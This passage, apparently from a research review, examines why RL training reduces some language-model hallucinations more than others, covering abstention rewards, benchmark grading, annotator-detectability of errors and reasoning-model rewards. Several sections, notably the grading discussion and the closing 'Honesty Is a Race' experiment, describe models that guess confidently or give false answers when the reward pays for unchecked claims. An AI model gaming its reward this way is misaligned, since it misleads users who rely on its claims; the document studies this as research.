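GRPO, the training algorithm, samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose three responses are wrong and one abstains. If abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, all four responses score the same and the policy learns nothing from the question. If abstention scores 0, it is above average and becomes more likely. Now suppose one of the three answers is right by luck. With abstention at −1, GRPO reinforces the lucky guess and discourages abstaining as strongly as answering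 wrongly. Over many questions, the policy learns never to abstain.

A simple rule covers all of these rewards. If the policy's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns more than abstaining when

p > (score for abstaining − score for a wrong answer) / (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer)

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention scores of −0.5 and 0.5, with Llama answering from retrieved documents.

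| Score for abstaining | Answering pays if *p* exceeds | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the score for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by about 1 point. Raising it further to 0.5 cut wrong answers by only 3.6 more points and right answers by 6 more. Under Binary RAR, an abstention gets the same reward as a right answer, so the confidence threshold for answering is 100% and answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The policy kept answering because the KL penalty held it near the starting checkpoint and replacing right answers with abstentions would not have raised its reward.

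The documents also changed how training reduced wrong answers. Before training, Llama got 48.8% of these questions right and 43.5% wrong. From that baseline, with abstention scored at 0, about a third of the fall in wrong answers came from extra right ones, compared with none of it without documents.

Although the policies were trained only on CRAG, they also abstained more on other kinds of question. On MuSiQue, where questions require several linked facts, Llama's rate of wrong closed-book answers fell from 64.7% to 16.0%. Learning when to abstain seems to transfer in a way that learning individual facts can't. Abstention can also transfer too widely. Wei and colleagues trained another policy to imitate "I don't know" on every question that the model had failed in all 256 attempts, and it then declined 91% of school maths problems. The policy trained by reinforcement learning with abstention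 scored 0 declined under 3% of them and was slightly more accurate than before training.

### Why this fits both explanations

Supporters of the checkability explanation can point out that knowledge-gap errors fell steeply once the reward could detect them, and rose when a judge of general quality replaced that reward. Supporters of the error-origin explanation can reply that the models never learned the missing facts. Training can turn source-contradicting errors into right answers because the right answer is in the prompt, but it mostly turned knowledge-gap errors into abstentions, and only when the reward made abstaining worthwhile. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ over whether an abstention counts as fixing the error.

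Replacing a wrong name with "I don't know" is a full fix if the only aim is fewer false claims, but only a partial one if the aim is to be useful. Even so, these results rule out the view that knowledge-gap errors resist training in general. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, Wei and colleagues' policy gave wrong answers to only 15.5% and abstained on the rest.

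Raters can reward "I don't know" without an answer key, so whether a policy abstains on the right questions is better evidence of what they could check than how often it abstains. But even a policy trained without a key might abstain on roughly the right questions, because the models already carry signals of whether they recognise an entity. Tian and colleagues' confidence score used a similar signal.

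An experiment could measure how much the evidence contributes by training three policies from one checkpoint with the same score for abstention. One would learn from an answer key, another from a judge with no evidence, and a third from the model's own consistency. If all three reached the same error rate with the same number of right answers, checkability would matter little for this kind of error.

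### Guessing as a response to grading

Wei and colleagues' results also suggest a third explanation for uneven hallucination reduction, in which the main problem is how answers are scored, rather than the rater's evidence or the difficulty of correcting the error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because developers grade them like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

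"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with the original training on text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, so a model can't work out the ones it has not seen. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that if a model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. This holds even if the text contains no errors.

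Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. They propose stating a threshold *t* in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing pays only above that level of confidence. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3, which is the figure in the later version.)

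Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published that version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with a new experiment. They gave four commercial models 4,326 short factual questions, then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the published scores, so they are rounded.

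| Model | Right: alone | Right: with safeguard | Wrong: alone | Wrong: with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy score, so a developer who picks models by accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. For the zero-penalty case, they changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers.

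This shows that the incentive exists but not that it caused the guessing, since nobody trained a model. One objection is that benchmarks test models rather than reward them during training, and that raters in RLHF can prefer an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, algorithms and models, so the scores shape the result indirectly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models that favour long, confident responses. This has some support from the earlier finding that many reward models score an attempted answer above an abstention even when the documents don't contain the answer.

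The *Nature* experiment also produced a result that is harder for the theory to explain. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling the models about the penalty was not enough to make them act on it. Years of development for accuracy may have left them overconfident, as the theory would suggest, but they may also just be poor at estimating their chances of being right.

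The theory covers some errors better than others. Most published papers are mentioned in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues describe their result as only a lower limit and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. They also accept that users rarely state a penalty for errors, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no room for a hedged answer such as "I would guess". In *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language post about the work, OpenAI stresses that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

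The way answers are graded could explain the uneven reduction even if raters caught every error. When the answer is in a supplied source, the model can usually find it, so giving no credit for abstaining matters little. When the model lacks the fact, abstaining is the only dependable way to avoid an error, and giving no credit for it discourages the model from doing so. Wei and colleagues' averages over four question sets allow a rough test because they include an ordinary RLHF policy for comparison.

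| Wrong answers | Llama, closed-book | Llama, with documents | Qwen, closed-book | Qwen, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.1% | 54.1% | 61.4% | 46.5% |
| RLHF | 57.8% | 49.6% | 62.5% | 45.6% |
| Verifier, abstention scores −1 | 63.3% | 47.7% | 70.6% | 50.1% |
| Verifier, abstention scores 0 | 20.5% | 18.8% | 12.9% | 14.6% |

Under RLHF, errors fell slightly when the model had documents and rose when it did not, a small version of the familiar pattern. An accurate verifier that gave abstention no credit widened the gap, and errors without documents rose more than they had under RLHF. Once abstention scored 0, errors fell in both settings, by 61% and 65% for Llama and by 79% and 69% for Qwen. In these experiments, how the reward treated abstention affected the uneven pattern more than whether it could detect the errors.

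That is good evidence for the grading explanation, but it comes from two small models answering short questions. The retrieved documents can also be irrelevant or wrong, so some errors in the columns with documents are knowledge-gap errors. Separating the two types more cleanly might leave a larger difference.

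## Uneven reduction when the reward is accurate for every error

In a converse test, researchers reward the policy by comparing its responses with reference answers instead of relying on raters, so an error lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not people would notice it. If limits on what raters can check are the only cause of uneven reduction, errors that people usually miss should become rarer as quickly as errors that people usually catch.

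*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* comes closest to this test. It measured how often people noticed each error, then trained three open models that answer questions about images.

### Sorting errors by whether people notice them

The dataset has 2,728 items, each with an image, a question and a reference answer. Of these, 1,829 include a false claim about the image. The other 899 contain only accurate claims, which discourages a model from rejecting everything. Five people judged each item with a 20-second limit, and the researchers used their judgments to sort the false claims.

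| Category | Rule | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | At least four of the five people caught the error | 1,114 |
| Elusive | At most two caught it, or three did with a median time above 12 seconds | 715 |
| Left out | Three caught it with a median time of 12 seconds or less | 207 |

For one photograph of a boat, 80% of people caught a false claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% caught a false claim that the boat was wooden. For a picture of a boy and a goose, everyone rejected a nonexistent toy gun, but only 40% noticed that the "blue candy" was a pacifier. The toy gun and the candy are both errors about objects, so the type of claim doesn't determine whether an error is easy or hard to catch. The easy and hard categories contain a similar mix of error types, including errors about objects, attributes and actions.

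Five judgements give only a rough measure. An error that 70% of all people would catch has a 53% chance of being placed in the obvious group and at least a 16% chance of being placed in the elusive one. But such random misplacement makes the two groups more alike, so it would tend to hide a difference in training rather than create one.

### What accuracy-only training removed

The researchers trained each model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only correct responses. Responses that matched the reference answer passed automatically. For the rest, a separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the full response with the image and the reference answer. It rejected needless refusals and responses that added a false claim to a correct answer. The five people's judgements did not affect this reward.

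The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, went from 50.45% to 76.58% correct on obvious items and from 27.94% to 44.49% on elusive ones. The relative error reduction, or suppression rate, was therefore

obvious: (76.58 − 50.45) / (100 − 50.45) = 53%

elusive: (44.49 − 27.94) / (100 − 27.94) = 23%

| Model | Obvious: correct | Elusive: correct | Obvious errors removed | Elusive errors removed | Gap in points |
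|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5% to 76.6% | 27.9% to 44.5% | 53% | 23% | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.0% to 82.6% | 37.9% to 58.9% | 49% | 34% | 14.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 53.4% to 80.6% | 32.7% to 56.8% | 58% | 36% | 22.6 |

Rater ignorance during training can't explain these gaps, because the reward didn't depend on raters' guesses. Human ignorance could still have affected the reward slightly through the reference answers, since people reviewed those and may have made more mistakes on elusive items. The judge model may also have misgraded more of the elusive items. But a gap of 15 to 30 points would require many such mistakes, so the results count against the view that uneven reduction comes only from what raters can check.

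### Why the gap does not prove the error-origin explanation

Every item includes the image it is about. The dataset compares errors that are easy to spot with elusive ones, and neither category represents facts that a model never learned. Whatever makes an error hard for people to notice may also make it hard for the model to notice. For example, both may mistake a small, half-covered pacifier for candy. Some elusive errors may therefore be closer to knowledge-gap errors, as with the image details that LLaVA couldn't make out, but the dataset doesn't label which ones.

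The starting error rates also differ, and relative error reduction depends on them. Under the earlier formula for the policy's odds of making an error, equal penalties divide the odds of every error by the same factor. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the odds of an obvious error fell from 0.98 to 0.31, a factor of 3.2. Dividing the odds of an elusive error by 3.2 would have lowered its error rate from 72% to 45%, a 38% reduction. The gap between the two reductions would then have been 14.5 points, even though both types were equally easy to train away when measured by odds.

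| Model | Actual gap | Gap if both types' odds had fallen by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 22.6 | 12.1 |

The gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost disappears on the odds scale. This model improved more on elusive items (21 percentage points) than on obvious ones (17). The other two models still show a difference of 10 to 15 points beyond what the starting rates predict. These comparisons are rough because the formula assumes all questions in a category are alike and this training had no KL penalty.

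Low starting accuracy also limits how much a model can learn from an accurate reward. DAPO samples eight responses to each question and discards the question if all eight are right or all eight are wrong. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, DAPO discards it less than 1% of the time. If the model is right only 5% of the time, all eight responses are wrong 66% of the time. Elusive items have lower starting accuracy, so they probably include more questions like this.

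The size of the gap also depends on the algorithm, so it is not a fixed property of the errors. On LLaVA-OneVision, the gap was 22.6 points with DAPO, 20.2 with GRPO and 10.1 with PPO. PPO and GRPO reached almost the same accuracy on elusive items (about 52%), but PPO removed 39% of the obvious errors, compared with 48% for GRPO.

Evidence from inside the models would show more directly how errors arise. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, had earlier sorted errors in much the same way. They averaged a model's activations separately for descriptions with obvious errors, elusive errors and no errors. They then subtracted the no-error average from each of the other two to get one direction per error type. They then removed one direction at a time while the model judged whether descriptions matched images.

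In all three models, removing one of the two directions reduced both types of error more than removing the other did. If the types had separate causes, removing each direction should have helped most with its own type. In LLaVA-OneVision, removing the obvious direction cut wrong judgements by 35 points on obvious errors and 27 on elusive ones, while removing the elusive direction cut them by 18 and 19. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the elusive direction had the larger effect throughout. The directions were still somewhat specialised, since removing the elusive direction always helped relatively more with elusive errors than removing the obvious direction did. The two directions also became more similar in the deeper layers. These results suggest a largely shared cause with some differences, though the test used only about 90 obvious and 55 elusive items.

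### Heavier penalties for errors that people miss

The researchers behind *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* also tried to close the gap. In their reweighted version, a right answer still earns 1, but a wrong one loses points in proportion to the share of people who missed the error:

reward for a wrong answer = −c × (share of people who missed it)

With c at 0.5, a wrong answer about the wooden boat scores −0.4 because 80% of people missed the error, while a wrong answer that everybody caught scores 0. An automatic controller raises c when the policy makes too many hard-to-notice errors and lowers it when the policy makes fewer.

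Like GRPO, standard DAPO divides rewards by their spread, which would cancel the heavier penalty. The reweighted version therefore differs from standard DAPO in both adding the penalty and omitting this division. The middle column below comes from a control that omits the division but has no extra penalty.

| Gap in points | Standard accuracy-only training | No division, no extra penalty | Reweighted |
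|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.8 | 36.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.8 | 17.7 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 22.6 | 24.0 | 13.2 |

The penalty narrowed the gap by about 11 to 17 points compared with this control. Accuracy on elusive items reached 54%, 65% and 65%, and accuracy on obvious items stayed within about 1.5 points of its level under standard training. The models could therefore correct elusive errors that accuracy-only training had left, once the reward put more weight on them.

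Ordinary RLHF tends to do the opposite, so supporters of the checkability explanation can reasonably expect it to widen any gap that exists under an accurate reward. The results are also compatible with the error-origin view, since elusive errors fell less in all three models even when they were penalized more heavily. With the weight c fixed at 0.5, the gaps barely changed from standard training (29.4, 14.3 and 22.9 points). Doubling c clearly narrowed them for two models but hardly at all for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

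Most of the improvement was on questions like those in training. Accuracy-only training removed 58% of LLaVA-OneVision's obvious errors in the dataset, but it lowered the model's score on CHAIR, which measures invented objects in image captions, only from 29.6 to 28.8 (lower is better).

### The errors that remain

If training removes obvious errors faster, the remaining ones should be harder to notice. To test this, the researchers had three versions of LLaVA-OneVision describe the same images, using a prompt that asked for bold guesses about unclear details. They picked 100 sentences with errors from each version, and ten people judged them without knowing which version had written them.

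| Version | Errors that people detected | Average time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 12.4 seconds |
| Accuracy-only training | 60% | 13.2 seconds |
| Reweighted training | 77% | 11.8 seconds |

In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people also accepted more wrong answers after training, but the reward model there gave higher scores to persuasive arguments. In this study the reward was accurate, and the remaining errors may have been harder to detect just because training removed the easy ones first. In the dataset, elusive items would make up 48% of the base model's errors and 59% of those left after accuracy-only training.

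That reasoning doesn't explain the third row. Elusive items would still make up 55% of the reweighted model's errors, more than for the base model, yet people detected a larger share of the reweighted model's errors. With 100 hand-picked sentences per version, the difference between 70% and 77% could easily be chance, and even the fall to 60% needs to be replicated.

### Rewards that check only the final answer

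A reward can be accurate for the final answer without depending on most of what a model writes. Developers train reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, largely on maths and programming problems where software can check the result. A wrong statement in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward if the final answer is right. For example, a model asked which of two composers was born first earns the full reward even if it gets both birth years wrong, as long as it has them in the right order.

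Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argued that this kind of training increases hallucination. They compared reasoning models with similar models without such training on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and the Chinese test HalluQA. The table gives the share of responses that were truthful or correct.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
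| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse on all three tests, as Li and Ng's argument predicts, but OpenAI's did better on all three. Li and Ng's other evidence includes several small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning. One of these scored 11.6% on HaluEval, which asks for the accurate answer out of two, so guessing would give 50%. A score that low suggests that the errors include unfinished or badly formatted responses as well as factual mistakes.

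Li and Ng also examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of the errors came from false steps in the reasoning. In the next largest group, the reasoning was right but the final answer didn't match it. They didn't look at questions where R1 was right and V3 was wrong, so this sample can't be used to tell whether reasoning helped or harmed overall.

Their theory is more useful for explaining why errors persist than why they increase. If a model has probability *p* of reaching the right answer, it gets a learning signal only on that share of attempts, and the noise relative to the average signal is

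√((1 − p) / p)

This is 1 when the model is right half the time and 7 when it is right 2% of the time. A model that is certain of a wrong answer never samples the right one, so it gets no signal. Neither problem depends on who judges the answers, which helps explain why hard errors can persist even when the reward is accurate. Li and Ng also explain a rise in hallucination by arguing that training must keep the model's outputs varied enough to find right answers, and that this variety produces false statements. That step depends on an assumption about how much exploration is necessary.

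They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an additional reward for each reasoning step. On questions with Wikipedia passages, an automatic checker gave each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The model's HaluEval score rose from 48% to 83%, and its score on a set of hard maths problems rose from 36% to 76%. A control model trained on the same questions with only the final-answer reward wrote responses of similar length, but its reasoning was less factual. This suggests that checking more claims reduces errors in those claims.

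### Replies and follow-ups

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 pairs of models on short factual questions without a source and found that the result depends on the rest of the training.

| Training that produced the reasoning model | Pairs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | Rose on both question sets in every pair |
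| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | Fell on both sets in two pairs; mixed in the third |
| Imitation only | 5 | Average over both sets fell in every pair |

DeepSeek-R1 beat V3 here, by 28.5% to 23.8% on SimpleQA, although it had lost to V3 in Li and Ng's tests. Recalling an obscure fact and resisting a popular misconception are different tasks, so both results can be right. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, which counts "I don't know" and unusable responses as failures, just like false claims. One model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45% to 16% after reinforcement learning alone, but the table doesn't show how much of that fall came from new false claims. Yao and colleagues also found that models in the two weaker groups had partly lost their internal signals of uncertainty.

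Researchers in 2026 have mostly accepted that final-answer rewards leave the reasoning unsupervised, and have tried to fix this. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that when small reasoning models answer from a supplied text, unsupported claims are more pronounced in their reasoning than in their answers. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalised unsupported steps and reported fewer hallucinations with no loss of correct answers.

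It is still unknown whether final-answer rewards cause hallucination. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no matched comparison in which one specific change improved reasoning and made a model less factual. Most studies compare finished models that differ in data, reward and algorithm. Yu and colleagues stress that this gap in the evidence doesn't show that the harm is absent. They call for an experiment that starts from one checkpoint, assigns different rewards at random and keeps everything else fixed over several seeds.

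### Paying for a claim without checking it

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran a small experiment of roughly this kind. Their rewards check one possible answer and pay for the other without checking it. For example, a model has to say whether a program works. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, and it earns *r* if a test confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it always earns *b*, even when the program is faulty. With *p* as the chance that the model finds a valid input, the honest answer about a faulty program pays more on average when

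p × r > b

This is the earlier rule for answering or abstaining, with the score for a wrong answer set to 0, and it fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading.

Most runs used logic puzzles with all the facts and rules in the prompt, and a 3-billion-parameter model had to say whether a conclusion followed. The reward for "it follows" did not require a valid proof, while the reward for "it doesn't follow" required the supporting work to pass a check. As a control, the researchers replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded "it doesn't follow" at random, at the model's starting success rate. The two rewards had the same average value at the start, but only the one with the check depended on whether the work was right.

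The researchers set the rewards so that the honest answer was worth slightly less than the false one (p × r was 95% of b) and ran each version four times. With the check, the share of honest answers on puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow fell at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. With the lottery, it collapsed in all four. Under the check, getting better at the supporting work raised the model's reward for honest answers until it exceeded the reward for false ones, whereas the lottery gave the model no incentive to improve.

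These were errors about information in the prompt, and they became dominant when the reward stopped depending on the truth. The models had not lost the information, because a simple probe fitted before training could still read the right answer to the same puzzles from the activations of models whose honesty had collapsed. This is unusually clean evidence for the checkability explanation, although the task is artificial and the researchers designed the reward to leave a loophole.

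The model's ability still affects the result. Suppose an unchecked claim receives a reward of 1. For a model that succeeds on 77% of its honest attempts, as this one did, those attempts bring more reward on average only if the reward for each success is above 1.3. For a model that succeeds on 10%, it must be above 10. Raising this reward can also lead to errors. When Bottman and Oblomkov made honest attempts worth three times as much as the unchecked answer, two programming models called about half of all correct programs buggy.
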